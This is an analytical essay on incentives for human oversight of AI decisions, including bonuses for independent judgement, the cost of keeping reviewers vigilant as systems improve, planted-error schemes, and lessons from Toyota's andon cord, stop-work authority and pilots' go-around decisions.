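Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, designed and tested a bonus for correct independent decisions. They began with a model of a rational person who knows exactly how accurate the AI is. The person can accept its answer or work out their own, and the model uses five quantities:

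- P_AI is the chance that the AI is right.
- P_H is the chance that the person would be right alone.
- γ is the reward for a correct final answer.
- β is the penalty for a wrong one.
- λ is the cost to the person of the effort needed to decide alone.

The expected values of the two choices are:

accept = P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

decide alone = P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good when

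P_AI ≥ P_H − λ ÷ (γ + β)

The person accepts some answers that are less reliable than their own judgement, because a small gain in accuracy is not worth the effort.

Suppose a loan officer earns £3 for a correct decision, loses £2 for a wrong one and would give up £1 to avoid the effort of a proper review. The officer would be right 80% of the time alone. A correct decision is worth £5 more than a wrong one, so avoiding £1 of effort makes up for a 20-percentage-point loss in accuracy, and the officer accepts the software's answer whenever it is at least 60% likely to be right. If it is 70% likely to be right, accepting it is worth £1.50 on average, while deciding alone is worth £1.00 after subtracting the effort, even though the officer is more accurate than the software.

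Larger stakes would narrow the gap, because the same effort would matter less. Holstein and colleagues instead add a bonus θ, which the person receives only for deciding alone and getting the answer right. The condition for accepting becomes

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) ÷ (γ + β)

The gap disappears when the bonus θ equals λ ÷ P_H. For the loan officer, that is £1 ÷ 0.8, or £1.25. The officer receives the bonus 80% of the time, so on average it exactly repays the £1 of effort. Deciding alone is now worth £2.00, and the officer accepts the software's answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right.

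An employer cannot easily observe λ or P_H, and both differ between people and cases. If the effort is worth only 40p to the officer, the £1.25 bonus would replace overreliance with underreliance, because the officer would reject answers that are up to 92% likely to be right.

Removing the gap is also not always sensible, because an employer should want the extra work only if the gain in accuracy is worth more than the time it takes. If a mistake costs the lender £1,000 and five minutes of an officer's time costs £3.33, the work is worth paying for when it raises accuracy by more than a third of a percentage point. The lender should therefore remove nearly the whole gap, but a company that sorts holiday photographs, where mistakes cost little, might reasonably leave most of it.

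### Testing the bonus on distorted images

Holstein and colleagues tested the idea on 180 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Each person had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, and chose to accept the answer or "solve" the image themselves. Solving took them to a second screen with all 16 categories, where the AI's answer no longer appeared.

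The researchers chose the 30 images so that the AI was right on exactly half. People and the AI were about equally good on ten images, the AI was better on another ten, and people were better on the remaining ten. Someone who always knew whether to trust the AI could have got 25 right.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of three payment schemes, with 60 people in each group. In every group, they could earn up to £1.80 for correct answers, plus £1 for taking part.

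| Group | Pay for a correct answer | Bonus for solving an image correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | None |
| Fixed bonus | 3p | 3p on every image |
| Targeted bonus | 3p | 6p on the 15 images where the AI's confidence was below 50% |

The targeted bonus had the best results for accuracy:

| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
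| Accuracy where people and the AI were equal | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy where the AI was better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| Accuracy where people were better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images on which people accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Average number of images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The most encouraging result is the gain of 7.4 percentage points on images where people were better than the AI, because overrides are most useful there. The fixed bonus produced no gain on those images. People with the targeted bonus also seem to have responded to which images carried it, accepting the AI's answer on 10% of the images with a bonus and 45% of those without.

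Both bonuses also made people accept the AI's answer less often on images where the AI was better. Acceptance fell from 73% with no bonus to 52% with the targeted bonus and 30% with the fixed one. The researchers describe this as under-reliance, but accuracy on these images rose. Some people may have solved them correctly, and others may have chosen "solve" and then given the AI's answer.

The targeted bonus made the work harder. People in that group scored about 4.6 on a standard questionnaire about mental load, compared with 4.2 in the group with no bonus. They also completed fewer images, though the difference from the no-bonus group could be due to chance. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images gives about 15 correct answers per person with the targeted bonus, 16 with no bonus and 17 with the fixed bonus. An employer with a fixed amount of work would have to weigh the slightly higher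 accuracy against the extra hours.

### Collecting the bonus without doing the work

The model leaves out a third choice, which is to claim the bonus and copy the AI's answer. The AI's answer disappeared when participants chose to solve an image, but they had seen it a moment earlier and only had to remember one word. Copying takes almost no effort and earns the bonus whenever the AI is right. For the loan officer whose software is 70% likely to be right, the three choices are worth:

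| Choice | With no bonus | With a £1.25 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the software's answer | £1.50 | £1.50 |
| Decide alone | £1.00 | £2.00 |
| Claim to decide alone, then copy | £1.50 | £2.38 |

Copying is now the best choice. The officer will honestly decide alone only if the software is less than 64% likely to be right, compared with 60% before the bonus. The bonus was supposed to raise that threshold to 80%, so copying cancels most of its effect.

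In the experiment, people with the fixed bonus chose to solve an image and then gave the AI's answer in 45% of cases, compared with 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with no bonus. Participants admitted to doing this for the money. One wrote that when the AI agreed with them, they would "take the additional bonus payment".

The 45% overstates the cheating, because a person who solves an image honestly can reach the same answer as the AI. Someone who solved every image and was right on 80% of those the AI got right would match the AI on at least 40% of all images. The group with no bonus had fewer matches partly because its members accepted the AI's answer about half the time, so they had fewer chances to solve an image themselves and agree with the AI. The experiment therefore shows that some people copied, but not how many.

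The fixed bonus was probably also too generous. Holstein and colleagues set it by assuming that solving an image takes 20 seconds. People in that group chose to solve most of their images and still completed 27 in five minutes, or one every 11 seconds. Solving took less effort than the researchers expected, so the bonus paid people to solve images even when the AI was more likely to be right.

### How strong is the result?

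The gain in overall accuracy was one percentage point, and the study was too small to establish it. Holstein and colleagues report an effect size of 0.09, meaning that the groups differed by 9% of a standard deviation, and a test statistic of 5.04. With 60 people in each group, an effect of that size would normally give a test statistic of about 0.5 (0.09 × √30), below the roughly 2 usually needed for statistical significance.

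The participant weights probably explain the difference. Each person's weight was n ÷ (p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of images completed and p is the person's accuracy. Someone who completed 25 images with 64% accuracy gets a weight of about 109. If the software treated that weight as 109 separate people, it would multiply the test statistic by √109, or about 10, which is roughly the size of the discrepancy.

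The same problem affects the gain on images where people were better than the AI. Its effect size of 0.25 would normally give a test statistic of about 1.4, but the reported statistic is 9.69. A new study would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large, and about 2,000 to detect the overall gain in accuracy.

The weights also distort some of the averages. People who never or always accepted the AI's answer count for more in the average acceptance rate. That is probably why the overall rate for the fixed bonus, 13.0%, is lower than the rate for each of the three kinds of image (17.7%, 29.7% and 15.4%), which would be impossible with an ordinary average. The finding that bonuses made people accept fewer answers is still convincing, because the effect sizes are above 1.3 and would be significant by the usual calculation. The evidence that bonuses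 made people more accurate is only suggestive.

### Other experiments with money

In other experiments, researchers have mostly paid people for correct final answers, however they reached them. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) points out that the laziest strategy is then to submit the AI's output unchecked. The next section examines what it costs to prevent this. These experiments still show whether money changes how people treat an AI's answer.

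Some findings support Holstein and colleagues' model. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, people who solved mazes with an AI's help overrelied on it less often when a correct solution earned a larger bonus. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake.

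Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found less benefit. At Google DeepMind, they had people check the accuracy of sentences written by an AI, and doubled the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences where a fact-checking AI had low confidence, the bonus did not significantly improve accuracy:

| Help from the AI | No bonus | Bonus |
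|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 72.4% |

When people worked without the AI's help, the bonus raised their accuracy on the sentences the AI would have got wrong from 61% to 67%. The increase was only just statistically significant. When they could see the AI's reasoning and verdict, a bonus did not stop them from accepting its wrong verdicts. Hiding the verdict seems to have prevented more overreliance than paying bonuses did.

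The design of the bonus may have limited its effect, because some raters had a better chance of earning it if they did less work. Raters needed only six ratings to qualify. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching 80% over six ratings but an 11% chance over 36, about the average number in the main experiments.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in which 2,784 people checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Half could win a £0.75 bonus by being among the most accurate 10%. The offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy, on how many errors people missed or on how many correct figures they changed. It was worth an average of only 7.5p per person, compared with basic pay of £1.95, so a larger bonus might have worked better.

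Rewarding effort may also have been the wrong approach, because a bonus cannot make people apply rules they do not understand. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. The experiment did support the idea that effort discourages overrides, since participants rejected fewer suggestions when they had to enter the correct figure themselves. Their accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct suggestions.

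Money can also increase reliance on an algorithm. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, had almost 1,500 people estimate prices. Those who earned more for better estimates, or competed for a prize, followed the algorithm more than those on fixed pay. An early summary of the study, *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, notes that experiments from 1986 and 1990 found the reverse. Incentives in those experiments seemed to make people waste effort when they should have used the algorithm.

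These results do not necessarily conflict. People who accept the AI's answer out of laziness should rely on it less when paid for accuracy, while people who ignore it out of pride or suspicion may rely on it more. An employer therefore needs to know which mistake its staff are making before it offers a bonus for independence, because Holstein and colleagues' bonus would worsen the decisions of people who already ignore the AI out of pride or suspicion.

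Most of this evidence comes from people doing short online tasks for small sums. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) notes that few studies of AI-assisted decisions discuss how payment may have affected their results. Professionals may have better reasons to concentrate. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weak or absent in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. If a doctor already cares about getting a diagnosis right, a few pence per case will add little motivation, and a bonus large enough to matter would also give the doctor more reason to game it.

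### What a lender would need

A targeted bonus depends on knowing when the software is likely to be wrong. In the image experiment, the researchers adjusted the AI's confidence scores to match its accuracy and offered the bonus when the score was below 50%. That cutoff would not work for loans. When a calibrated system chooses between two answers, the confidence score for its choice is always at least 50%, so the lender would never pay a bonus. The lender would need a higher cutoff and would have to check the scores after every update. If an update made the software overconfident, the lender would stop offering the bonus in cases that needed a person.

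Suppose the lender offers the bonus on the 1,000 decisions its software marks as uncertain, of which 88% are correct. An officer who would be right 90% of the time values three minutes of careful work at £2, so the model gives a bonus of £2.22 per correct decision. An honest officer would spend 50 hours on these decisions and earn about £2,000. An officer who copied every answer from the software would earn about £1,960 in a few minutes. Copying is more tempting here than in the image experiment because the software is right far more often, even on decisions it marks as uncertain.

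The lender can prevent copying by basing the bonus on a first judgement the officer enters before seeing the software's answer. Limiting this to uncertain cases would reduce the extra work.

The image experiment also had a correct label for every picture, but a lender has no such label for the applicants it refuses. If the lender pays bonuses only for loans that turn out well, officers earn nothing for a good refusal and will approve too many people. Basing the bonus on blind second reviews would cover refusals too. Holstein and colleagues suggest medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as suitable fields, because organisations there log decisions and often learn the outcome later. However, doctors may never learn the outcome for patients they do not test.

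Employers could also pay for the checking itself. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a payment that rises with the amount of checking a worker does. In the model, the payment reduces the number of workers who accept the AI's output unchecked, and it has the most effect on those who are moderately good at finding errors but have little reason to look for them. The employer does not need to know the right answer, but it has to observe the checking. If it counts documents opened or minutes spent on a file, staff can open documents without reading them, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

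Any of these schemes would also change workers' jobs. Holstein and colleagues say that employers should explain when a bonus is available, let workers help decide how much extra effort is acceptable, and pay them fairly for it. Their own experiment did not meet the last condition, because people with the targeted bonus found the work more demanding but could earn no more in total than the others.

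## Why does it cost more to pay for vigilance as systems improve?

A bonus for correct decisions rewards checking only when the check changes the result, which happens less often as software improves. Suppose the lender pays £1 for every correct final decision and its software is wrong 2% of the time. Over 100 decisions, a reviewer who accepts everything unread earns £98 on average. One who catches three-quarters of the errors and never reverses a correct decision earns £99.50, or £1.50 more for reading 100 files. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the same reviewer earns only 7.5p more than one who checks nothing. To restore the £1.50 difference, the lender would have to pay £20 for every correct decision, including all those the software gets right.

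Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the "human-AI contracting paradox". The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their research lists three ways a rational firm might respond, even when people and AI together would give the best results. The firm might limit or delay its use of advanced AI, let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps its staff engaged.

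### How fast the cost rises

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves two theorems about this cost. In its model, the software is wrong with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which costs them c(e) and catches an error with probability q(e). The employer cannot see effort and can pay only according to whether final decisions are right. Pay cannot be negative.

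The first theorem covers pay that rises in a straight line with the number of correct decisions, for a reviewer who cares only about average pay. To sustain a given minimum effort, expected pay per decision must be at least

C ÷ p

where C is a positive constant that depends on the effort the employer wants. Halving the error rate doubles this minimum. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case.

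The simplest version of the model sets q(e) = e and c(e) = e² ÷ 2. In pounds, an effort of 0.5 catches half the errors and costs the reviewer 12.5p per decision. If the employer pays R for each correct decision, the reviewer's expected gain is

R × (1 − p × (1 − e)) − e² ÷ 2

As effort increases, expected pay rises at the rate R × p and the cost rises at the rate e, so the reviewer stops adding effort when e = R × p. An effort of 0.5 therefore requires R = 0.5 ÷ p, which is £25 when p is 2% and £500 when p is 0.1%.

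The reviewer can earn most of this money without any effort. At the 2% error rate, a reviewer who never opens a file still averages £24.50 per decision. An effort of 0.5 raises the average to £24.75, so the lender pays that amount for work that costs the reviewer 12.5p. Spot checks do not reduce the spending, because a lender that checks a tenth of the decisions and pays only for those has to pay ten times as much for each.

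The second theorem covers every scheme that bases pay on whether final decisions are right, including prizes for high scores, as long as another correct decision never lowers pay. Expected pay must still grow without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, but the minimum may grow much more slowly than under straight-line pay. For a reviewer who cares only about average pay, the minimum rises with the logarithm of 1 ÷ p. When the error rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, that minimum rises by 77%, while the minimum for straight-line pay becomes 20 times as large.

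The proof assumes that one pay rule must work at every error rate. A lender that knows its current error rate could write a rule for that rate. At 0.1%, it could offer £824 for 1,000 decisions without a mistake. A reviewer who made an effort of 0.5 throughout would earn the payment 61% of the time, so the scheme would cost about 50p per decision instead of £500. However, the lender would have to know whether all 1,000 decisions were right, and it would need longer runs of decisions as errors became rarer. The reviewer would also get nothing 39% of the time.

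### When a better system costs more

The simple model can show when each of Bastani and Cachon's three responses makes sense. Suppose an uncaught error costs the lender £1,000 and the lender pays a fixed amount per correct decision. At each error rate in the table, the lender's cheapest choice is either to pay for full effort, which catches every error in this model, or to pay for no checking.

| System error rate | Pay for full effort, per decision | Loss with no checking, per decision | Cheaper choice |
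|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10 | £100 | Pay for checking |
| 5% | £20 | £50 | Pay for checking |
| 2% | £50 | £20 | Accept the errors |
| 0.5% | £200 | £5 | Accept the errors |

With the 10% system, the lender's cost is £10 per decision. Upgrading to the 2% system would double that to £20, so the lender has a reason to delay. If it already had the 2% system, it would let the errors through, even though full effort would prevent £20 of losses and cost the reviewer only 50p. With the 0.5% system, the lender needs no reviewer and is better off than with any of the others. The paradox is therefore most harmful when software is good but not yet good enough to run without a reviewer. Where a single error can kill someone, even very accurate software may still need one.

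Other economic models have similar results. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans found that an employer who wants effort from staff may invest less in making its AI reliable. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, Colliard and Zhao (2025) found that better AI can raise finance workers' pay because it makes investments more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks.

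*Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) gives another reason for the cost to rise. It assumes that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. In its model, pay for a successful result must be at least the extra cost of careful work divided by the chance that passable work fails. If careful work costs the worker £2 more and passable work fails 20% of the time, the firm must pay at least £10. If AI widens the £2 gap to £3, the minimum rises to £15. The firm may then redesign the job around passable work at low pay, even when careful work would create more value for the firm and worker combined.

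### Fines and payment for real catches

If pay could be negative, vigilance would not have to cost more as the system improved. Suppose the lender paid a fixed wage and fined the reviewer for each wrong final decision, £25 at a 2% error rate or £500 at 0.1%. Either fine would produce an effort of 0.5. The fines would average 25p per decision in both cases, because the larger one would apply less often. A wage of 37.5p per decision would cover the average fine and the reviewer's effort.

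Few people would accept such a job. In 10,000 decisions at the 0.1% error rate, the reviewer would earn £3,750, miss about five errors and pay about £2,500 in fines. There is a 13% chance that the reviewer would miss eight or more errors and end up owing the lender money.

The lender could also pay only for real errors that the reviewer corrects. The bonus would have to be £25 at 2% and £500 at 0.1%, but the average cost would again be 25p per decision. The theorems don't apply here because pay no longer depends only on whether the final decision was right. The lender would still have to recognise real errors, and a reviewer who could earn £500 from each would have little reason to help fix the software.

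The model also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. A reviewer who minded a missed error as much as losing £50 would need no bonus at the 2% error rate. At 0.1%, the lender would still have to pay £450 per correct decision to get an effort of 0.5, so conscientiousness helps less as errors become rarer.

### A bonus for planted errors

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proposes paying for planted errors instead. Each case has a small chance ρ, the planting rate, of being one in which the employer has deliberately made the software give a wrong answer. The reviewer gets a bonus b for each planted error they correct. They do not know which cases are planted, so they have to make the same effort on all of them. In the simple model,

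e = ρ × b

The software's error rate does not appear in this formula. If the lender plants errors in 2% of cases and pays £25 for each one corrected, effort is 0.5. The expected bonus is 0.02 × 0.5 × £25, or 25p per case, whether the software is wrong 2% of the time or 0.1%. Planting half as many errors and paying £50 for each one corrected would give the same effort at the same average cost.

Paying bonuses on planted cases has practical advantages over paying them for real catches, because the employer already knows the right answer to each planted case and the reviewer gets frequent modest bonuses instead of an occasional large one.

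The cost of catching each real error still rises as the error rate falls. At a 2% error rate, the reviewer corrects about one real error in every 100 cases, so the lender pays about £25 in bonuses for each. At 0.1%, the reviewer corrects one in every 2,000 cases, and each costs about £500. If an error costs the lender £1,000, the bonuses cost more than they save once the error rate is below 0.05%. The lender also has to create the planted cases and pay for the time spent reviewing them.

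The paper reports that its method cut the budget for two data-labelling tasks by about 80% and 70%. But the tests used simulated labellers that followed the same formulas for effort, so the savings are not evidence that real people would respond this way.

### Where the planted-error bonus could fail

The model requires planted cases to look like ordinary ones. If reviewers could recognise every planted case, they would make full effort on those and none on the rest. The lender would pay 50p per case, see a perfect score on planted errors and catch no real errors.

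It is harder to detect when reviewers recognize only some of the planted errors. In a study described earlier, airport screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. If the lender's reviewer could recognize a third of the planted errors at a glance, the reviewer would make full effort on those and an effort of about 0.34 on everything else. The catch rate would rise from 50% to 56% for planted errors but fall to 34% for real ones. A manager who saw only the rate for planted errors would think the reviewer had improved.

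The reviewer must also choose how hard to work before learning what kind of case it is, but in practice people look at a case and then decide how carefully to read it. Agarwal and colleagues found that people reduced their effort when the AI was confident. If the lender planted errors only among uncertain decisions, reviewers would learn that they could ignore the confident ones. Planting also has to be random, because with exactly one planted error in every batch of 50 cases, a reviewer who found it on the tenth could skip the other 40.

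The model's most serious omission is that reviewers never reverse a correct decision. When a task has many possible answers, such as naming the object in a picture, a reviewer who rejects the software's answer must supply the right one to earn the bonus. But a loan decision has only two possible answers, so a reviewer who reversed every decision without reading it would correct every planted error and earn 50p per case, four times what honest work is worth after subtracting the effort.

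The lender would therefore have to deduct money for wrong overrides. If the deduction were also £25, reviewers would have no reason to reverse a decision they thought was probably right. But a reviewer who wrongly reversed 1% of correct decisions would lose about 25p per case, which would cancel the average bonus, so the lender would have to pay a fixed wage as well. It would also need a blind second review or planted correct cases to find the wrong overrides.

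### Systems that fail predictably

Bastani and Cachon recommend AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is equally reliable at everything. If people can tell which tasks are likely to have errors, the firm can pay for vigilance only on those tasks.

The lender's software marks 1,000 of its 10,000 monthly decisions as uncertain, and 12% of these are wrong. In the simple model, an effort of 0.5 requires £4.17 for each correct decision:

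| Decisions the lender pays for | Pay per correct decision | Monthly cost | Errors corrected | Cost per error corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | £25 | £247,500 | 100 | £2,475 |
| The 1,000 uncertain ones | £4.17 | £3,917 | 60 | £65 |

If a new version marked only 500 decisions as uncertain and still got 12% of them wrong, the lender could keep the same rate and its monthly bill for vigilance would halve. But the lender would still need to audit some of the confident decisions or plant errors among them, since it would be paying nobody to check them.

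This arrangement makes a reviewer's judgement about the software more valuable. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its output, and recommends making inspection faster or easier. In the simple model, halving the cost of effort halves the pay needed at any error rate, but the pay needed still doubles each time the error rate halves.

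### Recruiters with better and worse algorithms

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people try less when they have a better algorithm. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each judged whether 44 applicants for a software engineering job were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which judgments were right.

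Recruiters were randomly assigned to work with a perfect algorithm, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, or none. They knew roughly how accurate their algorithm was. All of them could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy on top of their hourly pay. The first 12 applications were practice, and the main results cover the other 32:

| Algorithm | How often recruiters followed it | Time per application | Correct decisions |
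|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

The evidence that recruiters took longer with the weaker of the two imperfect algorithms is convincing, and it fits the theory that the same bonus produces less effort when errors are rarer. But recruiters with the 85% algorithm took about as long as those with no algorithm, so the experiment is better evidence that a weak algorithm slowed people down than that a good one made them careless. Despite the extra time, recruiters with the weaker algorithm did not click significantly more often to open parts of an application.

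The evidence on accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the two imperfect algorithms could easily be chance (p-value about 0.5). Dell'Acqua also used a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm scored higher, 7.37 to 7.16, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. Most of the benefit came from experienced recruiters.

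Recruiters with high-quality AI were right slightly more often than recruiters with no AI. Jason Collins criticised the account of these results in Ethan Mollick's popular book *Co-Intelligence*, which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters who used the 85% algorithm would have been right about 11 percentage points more often if they had always accepted its advice. He concludes that an employer should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive.

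The override rates support Collins's conclusion. Recruiters with the weaker algorithm rejected 47% of its recommendations, though only about 25% were wrong, so they wrongly overrode it in at least 22 of every 100 decisions. Despite their extra vigilance, they were about as accurate as the algorithm alone. His conclusion is less persuasive for jobs in which people have information the software lacks, which these recruiters could hardly have had.

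Collins also notes that the instructions described the better algorithm as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" with "some". He suspects that this wording mattered more than the accuracy figures. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more confident that the differences in time and effort would. Despite his criticism, the popular interpretation was still being repeated in 2026, when an article by Harvard D3, an institute at Harvard Business School, described the "Counter-Intuitive Power of 'Flawed' Predictions".

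People can fail to benefit from good AI even when they make an effort. Wharton Human AI Research also describes a study of hundreds of radiologists by Alex Moehring and colleagues. The AI alone was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but those who used it did no better on average than those who did not. They gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked that these were often based on the same information as their own judgments. Paying them more to be vigilant would not have corrected either mistake.

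Better AI can also improve the combined result. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model workers who divide limited time among projects. If the workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always raises their total output, because they spend less time on each project and complete more. If they overrate the AI, they cut their effort too far, and a better AI can lower total output over some range. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly.

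Qi and Wang found that correcting workers who underrate the AI can reduce a firm's profit, so employers may not always benefit from telling staff exactly how good the software is. The firm pays for the AI on every project, so it may want workers to take more care on each one than they would choose to. Workers who are too suspicious of the AI take some of that extra care without extra pay.

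## What do stop-work rules and no-blame reporting achieve?

Employers can also encourage people to intervene by giving them permission, help and protection from blame. Factories, oil refineries, building sites, airlines and hospitals have tried this, mostly for physical work with no automated decision to override. Permission to stop work seems to do little by itself. People stop more readily when help arrives quickly and they have another way to get the job done.

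### Toyota's andon cord

At a Toyota car plant, the process that may stop is a moving assembly line. Any worker can raise an alarm by pulling an "andon cord" or pressing a button. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) and the training firm Gemba Academy describe what follows:

1. A worker notices a faulty part, falls behind or needs help, and pulls the cord.
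2. The number of the workstation lights up on a board, and a tune alerts the team leader.
3. The line keeps moving towards a fixed position, which it reaches when workers have finished one complete job.
4. The team leader hurries to the workstation and helps to fix the problem.
5. If they fix it in time, the line never stops. If not, it stops at the fixed position.

The delay gives the leader time to respond. It also lets workers finish their current jobs before any stop, which makes the line easier to restart. According to Lean Blog (2026), most pulls do not stop the line. The cord is mainly a way to ask for help, so a worker can pull it without being sure that anything is seriously wrong.

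Calling a team leader for help works only if the leader is free to come. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) explains that team leaders are not supposed to spend all their time producing parts. When nobody is calling, they investigate the causes of earlier calls.

Lean Blog (2007) quotes a report that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while those at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled it twice a week. The report blamed Ford's low figure on generations of mistrust between its workers and managers. Gemba Academy gives a figure of 5,000 pulls a day for the Kentucky plant, so the exact number is doubtful, but by either count Toyota's workers pulled the cord far more often than Ford's.

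A fall in pulls can therefore be a bad sign. Taiichi Ohno, who developed much of Toyota's system, reportedly said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. The number of pulls depends on how many problems there are and how often workers report them, just as an override rate depends on both the software and the reviewer. If pulls fall from 2,000 a week to 1,000, the plant may have half as many problems, or workers may be letting half of them pass. Managers can check by counting the defects that inspectors and customers find later. If those have not fallen, workers are probably reporting fewer of the problems they see.

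### Stop-work authority

In oil, gas and construction, a worker with "stop-work authority" can halt a dangerous job, such as a crane lift or a pipe repair. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), a guide from the United Steelworkers union, defines it as a right to stop unsafe work until someone has investigated the hazard and dealt with it. *Stop Work Authority*, from the American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, describes safety as a "personal responsibility" of workers.

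A right to stop work gives workers more protection, but a duty to stop may get them blamed for carrying on if there is an accident. A specialist quoted in the magazine Safety+Health warns that stop-work authority can wrongly shift responsibility from the employer to its staff, which is close to Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone.

Workers have several reasons to hold back. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, lists being new to the job or crew, intimidation, and colleagues who say they have always done it this way. A 2018 focus-group study by Weber and colleagues also found that people worried about their job security and whether others would believe them.

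*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) found much less reluctance to stop work at a water utility. As part of a three-month study, a researcher went out with six crews who repaired pipes, often in or near roads. On more than half of the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Operators who worked alone handed over almost half of their jobs, either in full or in part.

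Crews usually stopped because another team had better equipment or more people, or because the work would outlast their shift. They told the scheduling office what the job needed, and nobody asked them to justify stopping. They did not generally think of stopping as a safety decision, although it often made the work safer.

Formal procedures had less effect. All but one of the crews said that a safety checklist they used that day contained a requirement they could not meet. These crews carried on anyway, because the next crew would have faced the same problem. The researcher saw a checklist requirement stop only one job, which was beside a railway and needed a trained observer. Stopping made sense there because the utility could arrange for an observer.

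Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew did not finish as planned, so their figures do not show how often workers refuse dangerous work. They also studied only ten operators on the repair crews, in an organisation where handovers were routine. But the study suggests that workers may not use a written right to stop if the only alternative to carrying on is to leave the job undone, because stopping then looks like a failure.

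A lender could similarly let loan officers pass a file to a specialist, instead of overriding the software, when they doubt a refusal but cannot prove it wrong. The lender should log these handovers separately, because counting them as overrides would make the override rate even harder to interpret.

The Safety+Health specialist thinks frequent use of stop-work authority indicates a larger problem, whereas frequent andon pulls are usually considered a good sign. Both views are reasonable. A plant should welcome many small requests for help, but if workers often have to refuse dangerous jobs, those jobs are badly planned.

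### Why pilots continue unstable approaches

An aircraft's approach is "unstable" if its speed, descent or position is outside set limits when it nears the runway. Most airlines then require a go-around, in which the pilots abandon the landing, climb and try again. The pilots are stopping a manoeuvre they control themselves, sometimes with help from an autopilot.

The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, sponsored a large study of why pilots so rarely comply. Its final report, *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), estimates that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. More recent US figures are only slightly better. *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024), by the government and industry safety group CAST, puts the rate at under 5% for unstable approaches generally and 18% for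 the most extreme ones. Pilots therefore go around more often when an approach is more extreme, but they still continue about four in five of the worst approaches.

The study surveyed 2,340 pilots. Those who had both gone around and continued an unstable approach in the past five years were randomly assigned to describe one or the other:

| | Recalled a go-around | Recalled continuing |
|---|---|---|
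| Rated the approach as risky or unmanageable (1 to 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Expected company support for a go-around (1 to 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Said their company reprimands go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
| Said their company reprimands continuing | 50% | 45% |
| Felt they had made the right decision (1 to 6) | 5.74 | 3.51 |

Fear of punishment for going around does not explain much of this. Few pilots in either group reported a policy of punishing go-arounds, and pilots in both groups expected their company to support them. The large difference between the groups was in how dangerous the approach seemed. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups contained different kinds of pilot, but a pilot who landed safely may still remember the approach as less risky than it felt at the time.

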